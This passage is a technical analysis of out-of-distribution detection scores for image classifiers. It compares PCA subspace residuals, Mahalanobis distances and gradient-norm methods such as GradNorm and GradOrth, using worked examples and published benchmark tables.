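Some ratios, including the regularised error of Guan and colleagues, divide a length measured from the training mean by one measured from zero. The formula in *NECO* applies P to the raw feature, but its pseudo-code passes the feature through a fitted PCA model, and common PCA software subtracts the mean at that step. If the mean is subtracted, the ratio is no longer the cosine of an angle and can exceed 1.

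### How many directions to keep

Adding a direction to the subspace never lowers an input's projection norm or ratio, and never lengthens its residual. This is true for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the effect on detection depends on which changes more. In the opening example, A fits the plane perfectly. If the detector keeps only the first axis, A has the lowest ratio, at 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the familiar input, 0.69 for B and 0.71 for C.

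Whether a ratio is high also depends on k. On average, a vector in a random direction in d dimensions has k/d of its squared length inside any k-dimensional subspace. With 29 directions out of 512, that share is about 6% and the ratio is roughly 0.24. With the 512 out of 768 that ViM keeps for ViT-B/16, the share is two thirds and the ratio is about 0.82.

A designer can fix k, the number of directions kept, or derive it from a retained-variance threshold. A threshold of 97% guarantees that the residuals of the training features contain at most 3% of the total variation. A fixed k gives no such guarantee, but it makes memory use predictable. The two rules differ most when the same setting is used for several layers. In the CIFAR-10 network of Ndiour and colleagues, one threshold kept sixteen times as many directions in one layer as in another of equal dimension.

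Published tests suggest that there is often a wide range of acceptable values, but the range differs between methods:

- **ViM.** Wang and colleagues found only small changes when they varied k widely on BiT and ViT-B/16. They call the number of classes a natural choice, and recommend between a third and two thirds of the feature dimension when there are fewer feature entries than classes.
- **NECO.** Ben Ammar and colleagues found that performance levels off once k passes a certain value, which depends on the network and the dataset. As a general rule, they suggest keeping 90% of the variance.
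- **Kernel PCA.** Fang and colleagues recommend about 90% for CoP, which scales features to unit length before PCA. For the later version with low-energy landmarks, Fang and colleagues found that the threshold has to exceed 99%, whereas the version with random features works best with a moderate one.

The ViM test probably understates how much the plain residual depends on k. ViM's energy term doesn't involve the subspace, and the constant α grows as the residuals of training images shrink, which offsets part of the change.

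For their main *NECO* results, Ben Ammar and colleagues chose the k that gave the lowest FPR95 for each combination of network, ID set and OOD set. This is impossible in deployment because it requires the OOD inputs that the detector is supposed to catch. NECO's lead over ViM on ViT-B/16 was only two percentage points of FPR95, so this tuning could account for it.

### Weighting the directions

The reconstruction error weights deviations equally in every discarded direction, even if in-distribution features vary ten times as much in one as in another. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing each squared coordinate by its variance.

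Let c_j be a feature's coordinate along the j-th principal direction, measured from the mean, and let λ_j be the variance of familiar features along that direction. Several scores, once squared, then have the form Σ_j w_j c_j² and differ only in the weights w_j.

| Score | Weight on the top k directions | Weight on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Projection norm | 1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 1 |
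| Mahalanobis distance | 1/λ_j | 1/λ_j |
| Reduced-rank Mahalanobis distance | 1/λ_j | 0 |
| Weighted residual | 0 | 1/λ_j |

A low projection norm suggests an OOD input, as does a high value of any of the other four scores. The principal directions are convenient for computing the Mahalanobis distance but not essential. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that the distance can also be written as an unweighted sum of squared coordinates along any independent directions v_j for which Σ_j v_j v_jᵀ equals the inverse covariance matrix.

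In the opening example, suppose familiar features vary around zero with variances of 16, 9 and 0.25 along the three axes. The familiar input then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. B has 1 + 1 + 36 = 38, so it stands out far more than it did by its residual. A and C have squared distances of only 0.09 and 1.5, so both look more familiar than the familiar input.

Researchers disagree about how to treat the directions of lowest variance. *ReMaD* (2026) treats them as noise that dividing by λ_j would magnify, so it uses the reduced-rank distance, typically with a threshold of 99%. *MaRS* (2026) uses a weighted residual because it considers deviations in those directions informative, given that familiar features are stable there. The reduced-rank distance would not detect an input like B, whose deviation lies entirely outside the subspace.

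The usual Mahalanobis score also differs from the reconstruction error because it measures the distance to the nearest class mean and uses the variance within classes, whereas PCA on all features includes the variance between classes as well. Suppose two classes lie at −5 and +5 on the first axis, each with a variance of 0.25. The total variance along that axis is 25.25, so PCA will probably keep it, and a feature at zero then has no residual. But that feature is ten standard deviations from either class mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 100.

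Wang and colleagues compared the residual and the Mahalanobis score on six ImageNet networks. Mahalanobis had the higher average AUROC on five of them, by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, and was 0.7 points lower on Swin. On BiT, its advantage came mainly from iNaturalist, where its AUROC was 85.7%, compared with 76.8% for the residual. On Textures, it was slightly worse than the residual. Telling iNaturalist's plants apart from similar ImageNet classes requires information about individual classes, so the class means may explain the improvement better than the weights do.

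### Scaling to unit length

Low Mahalanobis distances like those of A and C in the example also occur in real networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines why the Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. On NINCO, a hand-checked OOD set from Bitterwolf and colleagues, the score's FPR95 was 31.3% with one vision transformer but 58.2% with SwinV2.

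The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. In 1,024 dimensions, this implies that the features of a class should all have nearly the same length, but SwinV2's feature lengths vary much more, both within and between classes. Müller and Hein found that long features tend to get a large distance and short ones a small distance, whether or not the input is familiar. Many OOD inputs have short features, so the detector accepts them. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them. The same effect explains why the score can miss images of a single colour, which produce weak activations and therefore short features.

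The proposed remedy is to scale each feature vector to unit length before estimating the means and the covariance. Scaling improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. On SwinV2, it also roughly halved the mismatch between the classes' own variances and the shared one, from 0.26 to 0.12 on the paper's measure. On the transformer where the original score already worked well, the mismatch was 0.05 both before and after scaling.

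Scaling features to unit length also makes reconstruction error better at detecting OOD inputs. On the standard ResNet-50, Fang and colleagues found that plain PCA had AUROCs of 44.9% on SUN and 45.2% on Places. Both are below chance, so OOD inputs tended to have shorter residuals than ID inputs. With unit-length features, the AUROCs rose to 79.9% and 73.8%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) likewise found that, after scaling, OOD features tend to have longer residuals than ID features on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

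Scaling features to unit length before the SVD gives a different result from dividing the score by the feature's length afterwards. SVD weights each vector by its squared length, so a feature twice as long as another has four times the influence on the subspace. Scaling first gives every training image equal influence. Published results for ResNet-50 suggest that the order matters. CoP, which scales first, had an average AUROC of 83.9% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, while Ben Ammar and colleagues' projection ratio, which divides afterwards, had 72.1%. But the two studies chose k differently and may not have used the same trained network, so the order of the steps may explain only part of the difference.

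Scaling vectors to unit length discards any information in the length itself, so a vector of unusual length becomes indistinguishable from a familiar one that points the same way. When PCA then subtracts the mean, the lengths can become unequal again, so the projection norm, the residual and the ratio can still rank inputs differently.

### One subspace or one per class

A single subspace for all classes has to contain the directions that separate them, so it also contains the empty regions between them. This is why the feature halfway between two classes had no residual in the kernel PCA example. If each class has its own line, that feature has a residual of 0.71 from either line.

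A separate subspace for each class also allows for classes that spread in different directions. Ndiour and colleagues trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, using three-dimensional features so that they could plot them. The features of one digit spread mainly along one axis, unlike those of the other digits, so no single covariance matrix described all four classes well.

When each class has its own subspace, the detector also needs a rule for choosing which one to compare with a new input. If it uses the predicted class, every misclassified input is compared with the wrong subspace. The BiT network that Wang and colleagues tested classifies 81.3% of ImageNet images correctly, so this would affect nearly one in five familiar images. Many of these errors involve similar classes, whose subspaces may overlap, so the residual may still be small. But FPR95 is sensitive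 to even a small group of badly scored familiar inputs. Taking the smallest residual over all classes avoids this problem, but it also makes a small residual more likely for unfamiliar inputs, because each is compared with a thousand subspaces.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use such projections to clean up features before applying other scores. Their global version subtracts the overall mean and their class-wise versions subtract the class mean, so switching between them changes both the origin and the subspace. They found that the global version broadly helps convolutional networks, while the predicted-class version helps fine-tuned vision transformers.

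### How many samples the subspace needs

The strongest argument for a single subspace is often that each class has too little data to fit its own. A set of n vectors spans at most n dimensions, or n − 1 after centring. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and a ResNet-50 feature has 2,048 entries, so the training features of one class show no variation in more than 700 directions, even if new images of that class would vary there. Computing the Mahalanobis distance for that class would require dividing by zero in those directions. If the detector instead uses reconstruction error and keeps the whole span of a class, the error is zero for every training image but usually not for a new image of the same class. A threshold based on the training images would then reject nearly everything, so it has to be set on in-distribution images that were not used to find the subspace.

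*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) avoids the shortage of images by giving each class a subspace of only 16 dimensions, which leaves about 80 ImageNet images per dimension. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance inside the predicted class's subspace, so nothing outside that subspace affects it. The method also adds 0.001 to each variance, which caps each direction's weight at 1,000.

Having more samples than dimensions creates the opposite problem. Unless the features are confined to a smaller space, d samples are generally enough to span all d dimensions, because even slight noise has components in every direction. If the detector keeps the whole span, P is the identity matrix, so every residual is zero, every ratio is 1, and the projection norm is the length of the feature. A useful subspace score therefore generally requires discarding the weaker directions. In the middle layer that Ndiour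 and colleagues examined, the training features spanned 255 of 256 dimensions, so keeping their span would have left only one direction in which to detect anything.

Between these extremes, the number of samples needed depends on the weights. The Mahalanobis distance weights each direction by the inverse of its variance, and small variances are hard to estimate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With n samples in d dimensions, the estimated variances then range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², by the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory. With four samples per dimension, they range from 0.25 to 2.25, so the weights differ by up to a factor of nine when they should all be equal. ViM used 200,000 images for features with 2,048 entries, or about 98 samples per dimension, and at that ratio the estimates stay between about 0.8 and 1.2.

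The reconstruction error depends only on the subspace and doesn't use inverse variances. The accuracy of a subspace estimated from a sample depends mainly on the gap between the variances of the last kept direction and the first discarded one. If these variances are nearly equal, a slightly different sample can swap the two directions. The swap barely changes the average residual of familiar inputs, but it can noticeably change the residual of an unfamiliar input that lies along one of the two directions.

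Ndiour and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by cutting their detectors' training data to 20% (10,000 images for CIFAR-100). They tried the reconstruction error and the Gaussian score inside the subspace, each with ordinary and kernel PCA. AUROC fell by less than one percentage point in most cases, and by more than five in only a few.

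## What does the norm of a full gradient measure?

The norm of the full gradient can serve as a score without any subspace, because it may differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This score needs no training images, stored directions or choice of k. A gradient-based subspace score therefore has to detect unfamiliar inputs better than the norm does to justify the extra work.

The result depends heavily on the target chosen for the loss, which can even reverse which inputs get the larger gradients.

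### Two opposite expectations

We might expect unfamiliar inputs to produce large gradients. Training makes the loss small on the training data, so similar inputs should require only small changes to the parameters, and novel inputs larger ones. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, called this "re-learning-stress". They used the predicted class as the target and tested networks trained on handwritten digits. The Euclidean norm of the gradient separated correctly classified digits from letters with an AUROC of 87.3%, slightly below softmax probability (87.6%).

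In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) computed gradients using a label that marks every class as present, unlike any training label. They reasoned that a familiar input would only require the network to connect existing features to this label, while an unfamiliar one would also require new features. In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, gradients were much smaller for MNIST test images than for colour photographs. A follow-up, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), found that this gap was smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and smaller still for one trained on ImageNet.

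Lee and AlRegib's detector feeds the squared gradient norms from all layers into a small network trained on both ID and OOD examples. The network had therefore already been trained on SVHN gradients when it reached an AUROC of 99.8% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which is based on the opposite expectation, that a large gradient suggests a familiar input. Its target is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. Familiar inputs tend to get confident predictions, which are far from uniform and therefore produce large gradients.

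The two expectations are compatible because they involve different targets. Suppose a three-class network predicts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for a familiar input and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for an unfamiliar one. With the predicted class as the target, the absolute entries of the error vector add up to 0.2 for the familiar input and 1.2 for the unfamiliar one. With the uniform target, they add up to 1.13 for the familiar input and 0.13 for the unfamiliar one. Huang and colleagues observed the same reversal on ImageNet, where the uniform target worked much better, with an FPR95 48 percentage points lower on SUN.

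### Why the score is a product

GradNorm starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution u and the predicted probabilities p. The divergence is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For C classes, it is

D(u‖p) = −(1/C) Σ_k log p_k − log C

Substituting the softmax formula for p_k gives

D(u‖p) = log Σ_j exp(f_j) − (1/C) Σ_k f_k − log C

The derivative of the first term with respect to the logit f_k is p_k, and that of the second is −1/C. The error vector therefore has entries e_k = p_k − 1/C. The last-layer gradient is again ehᵀ, a table with entries e_k h_i. GradNorm takes the L1 norm of this table, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

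S(x) = Σ_k Σ_i |e_k h_i| = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_k |1/C − p_k|

The score is thus a feature norm times a confidence term. For the earlier example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the feature h = (2, 1), the feature norm is 3 and the confidence term is 0.73, so the score is 2.2. Adding up the absolute values of all six gradient entries gives the same number.

The confidence term is zero for a uniform prediction and, when there are many classes, approaches 2 as the prediction puts all its probability on one class. It is twice the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, from the prediction to the uniform distribution.

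Computing the score requires no backpropagation, because running the network forwards already gives h and p.

The factorisation also suggests why the predicted class is a poor target. With that target, the gradient norm is 2‖h‖₁(1 − p_max), where p_max is the largest predicted probability. Familiar inputs tend to have a smaller 1 − p_max, but on this ImageNet network they also tend to have a larger feature norm ‖h‖₁, so the two factors shift the gradient norm in opposite directions. With the uniform target, both factors tend to be larger for familiar inputs.

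### How much each factor contributes

Huang and colleagues derived the factorisation and tested each factor separately, using a BiT ResNet trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in per cent on Huang and Li's four OOD sets, with the energy score for comparison.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature norm alone | 74.3 | 78.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 74.7 |
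| Confidence term alone | 88.5 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 76.1 | 81.7 |
| GradNorm | 90.3 | 89.0 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 86.3 |
| Energy | 88.5 | 85.3 | 81.4 | 75.8 | 82.7 |

Neither factor alone outperforms energy on average, but their product, GradNorm, does, so each factor must contain information the other lacks. The gain is larger in FPR95, which is 54.7% for GradNorm and 71.0% for energy.

An experiment with temperature supports the factorisation. Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before softmax, so a low T makes every prediction nearly certain. The confidence term is then almost the same for every input, so only the feature norm should affect the ranking. At T = 0.0625, GradNorm's average AUROC was 74.7%, the same as that of the feature norm alone.

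Huang and colleagues also compared L1 with other L_p norms, which raise the absolute values of the entries to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. The L_p norm of ehᵀ equals the L_p norm of e times the L_p norm of h, so changing p changes both factors. The average FPR95 was 76.8% with the L2 norm, but stayed between 54.7% and 56.6% for values of p from 0.3 to 1. Within that range, results on individual test sets changed much more than the average. Lowering p from 1 to 0.8 improved FPR95 on Textures from 61.4% to 33.4% but worsened it on iNaturalist from 50.0% to 66.3%.

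GradNorm's results also vary between networks. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Huang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.7% on a ResNet-20, while Lee and colleagues measured 59.4% on a ResNet-18. On a DenseNet trained on SVHN, GradNorm's AUROC was between 37% and 43% on all six OOD sets, well below chance. The feature norm probably caused this. Softmax probability had AUROCs above 91% on the same network, so the outputs separated the two groups. If OOD inputs have longer features than ID inputs, multiplying by the feature norm can reverse the ranking.

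### Removing the gradient

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, asked whether these methods need gradients. For networks trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10, they used the other two datasets as OOD data, which gives six pairs. On each pair they compared seven gradient scores, computed both from all layers' gradients and from the last layer's alone, with two confidence terms that use only the predicted probabilities.

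One of the seven was GradNorm. Another was ExGrad, which Igoe and colleagues designed themselves. It treats each class in turn as the target, computes the L1 norm of the gradient, and averages the norms using the predicted probabilities as weights. If the target is class k, the absolute entries of the error vector add up to 2(1 − p_k), so the last-layer version is

ExGrad(x) = 2‖h‖₁ · Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

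The sum is small for confident predictions, so a high ExGrad score suggests an OOD input, unlike a high GradNorm score.

The table shows AUROC in per cent for the last-layer versions and for GradNorm's confidence term.

| ID set | OOD set | Confidence term | GradNorm | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 99.0 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 |
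| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.8 | 99.5 | 91.9 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 81.1 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 |
| Average | | 93.5 | 90.6 | 92.5 |

ExGrad's confidence term averaged 93.3%, and the all-layer version of ExGrad averaged 92.6%. Both confidence terms therefore beat all seven gradient scores on average. The lead over ExGrad is about one percentage point, which is small compared with the differences between pairs. The comparison with GradNorm is more informative, because the feature norm made detection worse on five of the six pairs. The exception was CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it raised AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%.

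A good AUROC doesn't always mean that a score's formula works as intended. One of the other gradient scores averages the gradients of log p_k over the classes, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and then takes the norm of that average. The average is zero for every input, because the weighted gradients add up to the gradient of Σ_k p_k, and this sum is always 1. The AUROC should therefore be 50%, but the study reports 72.5% for all layers and 74.1% for the last layer. Those values must come from rounding errors or from code that differs from the formula.

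### The feature norm on ImageNet

Confidence terms alone performed worse on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues multiplied several output scores by the feature norm, using the same kind of BiT network and the same four OOD sets as Huang and colleagues. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

| Output score | Alone | Times ‖h‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |
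| GradNorm's confidence term | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| ExGrad's confidence term, reversed | 79.9 | 74.8 |

The third row's product is GradNorm. Energy times the feature norm, which Igoe and colleagues did not derive from a gradient, beat it on all four OOD sets. They concluded that GradNorm works because it combines information from features and outputs, and that other combinations can work at least as well. They reached 91.7% by replacing the feature's L1 norm with an L_p norm at p = 0.3. But they chose that value using the test sets, so the result shows what might be possible, not what a deployed detector would achieve.

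ExGrad fell to 69.4% on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues did not explain the drop, but a possible reason follows from the factorisation. Familiar inputs tend to have long features on this network, which raises their ExGrad score and makes them look unfamiliar, while their confident predictions lower the score. These two effects oppose each other, as they do in the gradient for the predicted class.

That reason doesn't explain the last row of the table. Reversing the confidence term, by subtracting it from 1, makes it higher for confident predictions, so multiplying it by the feature norm should help. Instead, the product had almost the same AUROC as the feature norm alone on every OOD set. This would happen if the reversed term barely varied between images, but with 1,000 classes, the printed formula gives values from 0.001 to 1. The code may have computed something else, so the row is weak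 evidence about combining the two factors.

### Gradients from deeper layers

For the last layer, the critique follows from algebra alone. The feature h and the output p determine the gradient, so its norm can't contain any information beyond what they contain.

The algebra doesn't extend to earlier layers. In an earlier fully connected layer, the gradient for one input is still an outer product, now of the layer's input and a backpropagated error vector. That error vector depends on the weights of later layers and on which ReLU units are active, so h and p don't determine it. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, and the norm generally doesn't factorise.

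Taking the gradient norm over all layers instead of only the last has so far brought little or no improvement in detection. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found an average AUROC of 76.4% for the first block of layers, 85.1% for the fourth and last, 81.1% for all parameters together and 86.3% for the final layer alone. In the six-pair experiment, using all layers instead of the last one changed the mean AUROC of the seven gradient scores by between −2.5 and +1.1 percentage points.

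Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that gradients reveal which features a network lacks. They added one training image per class to ExGrad's loss, so that fitting the new input would also require still classifying the known classes correctly. If missing features were the reason gradients work, the all-layer version should have done better than the last-layer version, but its mean AUROC was lower, at 78.7% against 92.5%.

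The averages make this result look more decisive than it is, because the entire gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version performed at chance. On the other four pairs, both versions averaged about 93%. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the training images add a vector that is unrelated to the test input. If that vector is large, it can mask the test input's own gradient, which may have happened with CIFAR-10.

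Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, accept that gradient scores often fail to beat simple output scores, but they give a theoretical argument for ExGrad. They argue that small random changes to a network's parameters should alter its predictions more on inputs about which it has learned little. They prove that an ExGrad-type average of gradient norms, multiplied by the typical size of the parameter change, is an upper bound on the expected change in the prediction, measured by KL divergence. But the bound may not rank inputs in the same order as the expected change itself.

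The average of squared Euclidean norms is more closely linked to the expected divergence. The two are proportional, up to higher-order terms, when the noise is small, independent and of equal variance in every parameter. Igoe and colleagues tested this average as one of seven scores. Using all layers, it had a mean AUROC of 92.1%, below both confidence terms. Sensitivity to the parameters therefore didn't improve on the output alone in those experiments.

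All these tests use only the gradient's size. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this ignores the information in its direction. In the last layer, h and p also determine the direction, so projecting that gradient, as GradOrth does, can only combine the same information differently. In deeper layers, the direction can carry information that h and p lack, and neither GradNorm nor the experiments by Igoe and colleagues measure that information.

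## What does GradOrth compute when it projects a gradient?

GradNorm measures the last-layer gradient in every direction, including those in which the features of in-distribution (ID) data have almost no component. Behpour and colleagues argued that this may make the full gradient noisy. Their method, GradOrth, measures only the part of the gradient that lies in a subspace computed from ID data. It works in five steps.

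1. **Collect features.** Pass a few random ID images per class through the trained network and store the vectors that enter the last layer as the columns of a matrix R. Behpour and colleagues used ten images per class for ImageNet, which gives 10,000 vectors, and five per class for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
2. **Find the subspace.** Apply SVD to R without subtracting the mean, and keep the fewest leading directions that account for 97% of the total squared length. These directions give the projector P = UUᵀ.
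3. **Compute the gradient.** For a new input, compute the gradient G of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last-layer weights. The target is the uniform distribution, as in GradNorm.
4. **Project it.** Multiply G by P, which projects each row of the gradient onto the subspace.
5. **Take the L2 norm.** Square all the entries of GP, add them up and take the square root. A low value suggests an OOD input.

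The vectors in R are features, although Behpour and colleagues call them the last layer's "representations", which could also mean its outputs, the logits. They give the vectors' size as 2,048 for ResNet-50, which is the size of the feature, and the multiplication in step 4 works only for vectors of that size.

Suppose the principal subspace is the plane of the first two axes, and a three-class network predicts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for an input with the feature vector (4, 3, 0.5). The error vector is the prediction minus one third in each entry, or about (0.57, −0.28, −0.28). The first row of the gradient is 0.57 times the feature vector, about (2.27, 1.70, 0.28), and the other two rows are both about (−1.13, −0.85, −0.14). Projection sets the third entry of every row to zero. The GradOrth score is the L2 norm of the projected gradient, about 3.5.

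### The argument from the span of the inputs

GradOrth takes its subspace from features but uses it on gradients. To justify this, Behpour and colleagues point out that the gradient for one training image is ehᵀ, so every row is a multiple of the feature h. The gradient for a batch is the sum of such tables:

G = e₁h₁ᵀ + e₂h₂ᵀ + … + e_n h_nᵀ

Each row of the last-layer gradient is a weighted sum of the features in the batch, so gradient descent can change the last-layer weights only within the span of the training features. Behpour and colleagues infer that a new input has little in common with the training data if its gradient has a small projection onto this span.

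The algebra is correct, but it also holds for OOD inputs. The gradient of an OOD image lies along that image's own feature, and the algebra does not imply that this feature lies outside the subspace. Whether the gradient lies outside the subspace therefore depends on whether the feature does, which only experiments can determine.

Seleznova and colleagues raise a different objection. They see no formal reason why the main directions of the features should correspond to meaningful directions among the gradients. For the last layer, the formula gives part of the answer. Projecting ehᵀ gives e(Ph)ᵀ, so the gradient keeps the same share of its squared length as the feature does. If the subspace holds 97% of a familiar feature's squared length, it also holds 97% of the gradient's.

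The objection is stronger if it concerns the size of the subspace. GradOrth's projection leaves unchanged any table whose rows lie in the feature subspace, whatever the error vector. With k directions and C classes, such tables form a space of Ck dimensions, and the gradients of familiar inputs may occupy far fewer. Suppose three classes have their features along three perpendicular axes, and the network classifies familiar inputs with near certainty. The feature subspace is then the whole space, so the projection removes nothing from any gradient.

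However, the three familiar gradients span only three of the nine dimensions. For a feature halfway between the first two axes, the network predicts 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and only a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies in the span of the familiar gradients. GradOrth's projection does not detect this mismatch, although the low confidence still reduces the score.

### What "orthogonal projection" means here

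In linear algebra, the orthogonal projection of a vector z onto a subspace is Pz, the part of z inside the subspace. Behpour and colleagues use the term for the residual, the part outside the subspace. This is why they say that a large orthogonal projection, "i.e., a small projection value", marks an input as OOD. Their formula for the score uses the ordinary projection, Pz.

The statement also treats a large residual and a small projection as equivalent, which is true only for gradients of equal length.

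### The score is a product

Since the projected gradient is e(Ph)ᵀ, its entries are the products e_k(Ph)_i. Squaring and adding them gives a product of two sums, so the score is

S(x) = ‖e‖ · ‖Ph‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Behpour and colleagues do not write out this formula, but it follows directly from theirs. In the earlier example, the error vector has length 0.69 and the projected feature (4, 3, 0) has length 5, so their product is again about 3.5.

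With this formula, GradOrth needs less computation than its description suggests. Like GradNorm, it needs no backpropagation, and it projects the feature once instead of projecting all 1,000 rows of a ResNet-50 gradient. The norm of Ph also equals the norm of Uᵀh, which has only k entries, so Ph itself doesn't have to be computed.

With a uniform target, the error vector's length depends only on the predicted probabilities:

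‖e‖² = Σ_k p_k² − 1/C

For ImageNet, 1/C is only 0.001, and the sum of squares lies between p_max² and p_max, where p_max is the largest probability. The length of e is therefore roughly between p_max and its square root, which is about 0.90 to 0.95 when p_max is 0.9 and about 0.30 to 0.55 when p_max is 0.3. So GradOrth on ImageNet is close to the maximum softmax probability multiplied by a projected feature norm.

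GradNorm is also a feature norm times a confidence term, so GradOrth differs from it in only two ways. It measures lengths with the L2 norm instead of the L1 norm, and it projects the feature first. The effect of the projection is easiest to see when the score is written with the projection ratio q = ‖Ph‖/‖h‖:

S(x) = ‖e‖ · ‖h‖ · q

The first two factors give the L2 norm of the full gradient. Projection multiplies this norm by a ratio between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 for most familiar inputs. Projection can reverse the order of two inputs only if their ratios differ by a larger factor than their full-gradient norms. Suppose a familiar input has a norm of 3.0 and a ratio of 0.98, and an unfamiliar one has a norm of 3.3 and a ratio of 0.85. Projection lowers their scores to about 2.9 and 2.8, so the familiar input now ranks higher. If the unfamiliar input's norm were 3.6, it would still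 rank higher after projection.

If the network makes the same prediction for the familiar feature (4, 3, 0.5) and the unfamiliar feature (4, 3, 3), the full-gradient norm is 3.5 for the familiar input and 4.0 for the unfamiliar one. Because a larger norm indicates familiarity, the unfamiliar input looks more familiar. The difference comes entirely from the third axis, where familiar features barely vary. GradOrth ignores that axis and gives both inputs 3.5. With GradOrth, an unusual component therefore doesn't make an input look more familiar, but it doesn't make the input look less familiar either, as it would with the reconstruction error.

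### The angle would make the gradient irrelevant

Behpour and colleagues explain GradOrth by the angle between the gradient and the subspace. In their drawing, a wide angle marks an OOD input and a narrow one marks a familiar input. The cosine of that angle is the projected gradient's length divided by the full gradient's length:

‖e‖‖Ph‖ / (‖e‖‖h‖) = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

If GradOrth measured the gradient's angle to the subspace, the error vector would cancel and the score would equal the feature's own projection ratio, which uses nothing from the gradient except the direction of h. The prediction and the choice of target affect GradOrth only because it measures the length of the projected gradient.

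A low GradOrth score can come from a wide angle, an uncertain prediction, or a short feature that lies entirely within the subspace. On a ResNet-50, Ben Ammar and colleagues' projection ratio had an average AUROC of only 72.1% on the same four OOD sets. Their implementation may use a different origin and number of directions than GradOrth's angle, but the result suggests that the angle alone would not be a strong detector.

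### The target decides the direction of the score

In their August 2023 preprint, Behpour and colleagues don't specify the target for a test input. In the version published at NeurIPS, they follow GradNorm and compare the prediction with a uniform target, which they implement as "an all-one vector".

As with GradNorm, the choice of target can reverse the ranking. The next table shows this for two inputs whose projected features both have length 5. The network predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for the confident input and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for the uncertain one.

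| Target | Error vector | Score, confident | Score, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1/3 for each class) | p − 1/3 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| All ones | 3p − 1 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| All ones, with the formula "p minus target" | p − 1 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Predicted class | p minus 1 for that class | 0.6 | 3.7 |

A reader who implemented the preprint with the predicted class as the target would therefore have built a detector whose confidence factor worked backwards.

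An all-one vector isn't a probability distribution, since its entries add up to C instead of 1. If software differentiates the cross-entropy loss directly, this doesn't change the ranking of the scores. The error vector is then Cp − 1, which is C times the error vector for a uniform target, so every score grows by the same factor.

The third row shows an error that can occur when the gradient is derived by hand. Behpour and colleagues' appendix gives the derivative as the prediction minus the target, which is correct only when the target's entries add up to 1. For an all-ones target, this formula gives p − 1. With 1,000 classes, the length of p − 1 is always between 31.59 and 31.61, so it barely affects the ranking. The score would then depend almost entirely on the projected feature norm and hardly at all on the network's confidence.

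Behpour and colleagues released no code, according to Seleznova and colleagues, so we can't check the original code to see which version produced the published numbers. Seleznova and colleagues rebuilt GradOrth from its description, using a uniform target and the main directions of last-layer features. They built it inside their software for GradPCA, whose own score is a projection ratio, and they don't specify whether the rebuilt GradOrth kept the norm or used the ratio instead. If it used the ratio, the target would have had no effect.

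### The published results

Behpour and colleagues tested GradOrth on ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50 and Huang and Li's four OOD sets. They ran GradNorm using its official code and copied most other results from the paper that introduced ASH. ASH-B, the strongest competitor on average, removes most of a feature's entries and sets the rest to a common value before computing the logits. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

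| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 55.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Energy | 55.7 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| GradNorm | 42.5 | 40.7 | 43.5 | 34.5 | 40.3 |
| ASH-B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 33.5 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| GradOrth | 11.0 | 19.6 | 33.7 | 11.2 | 18.9 |

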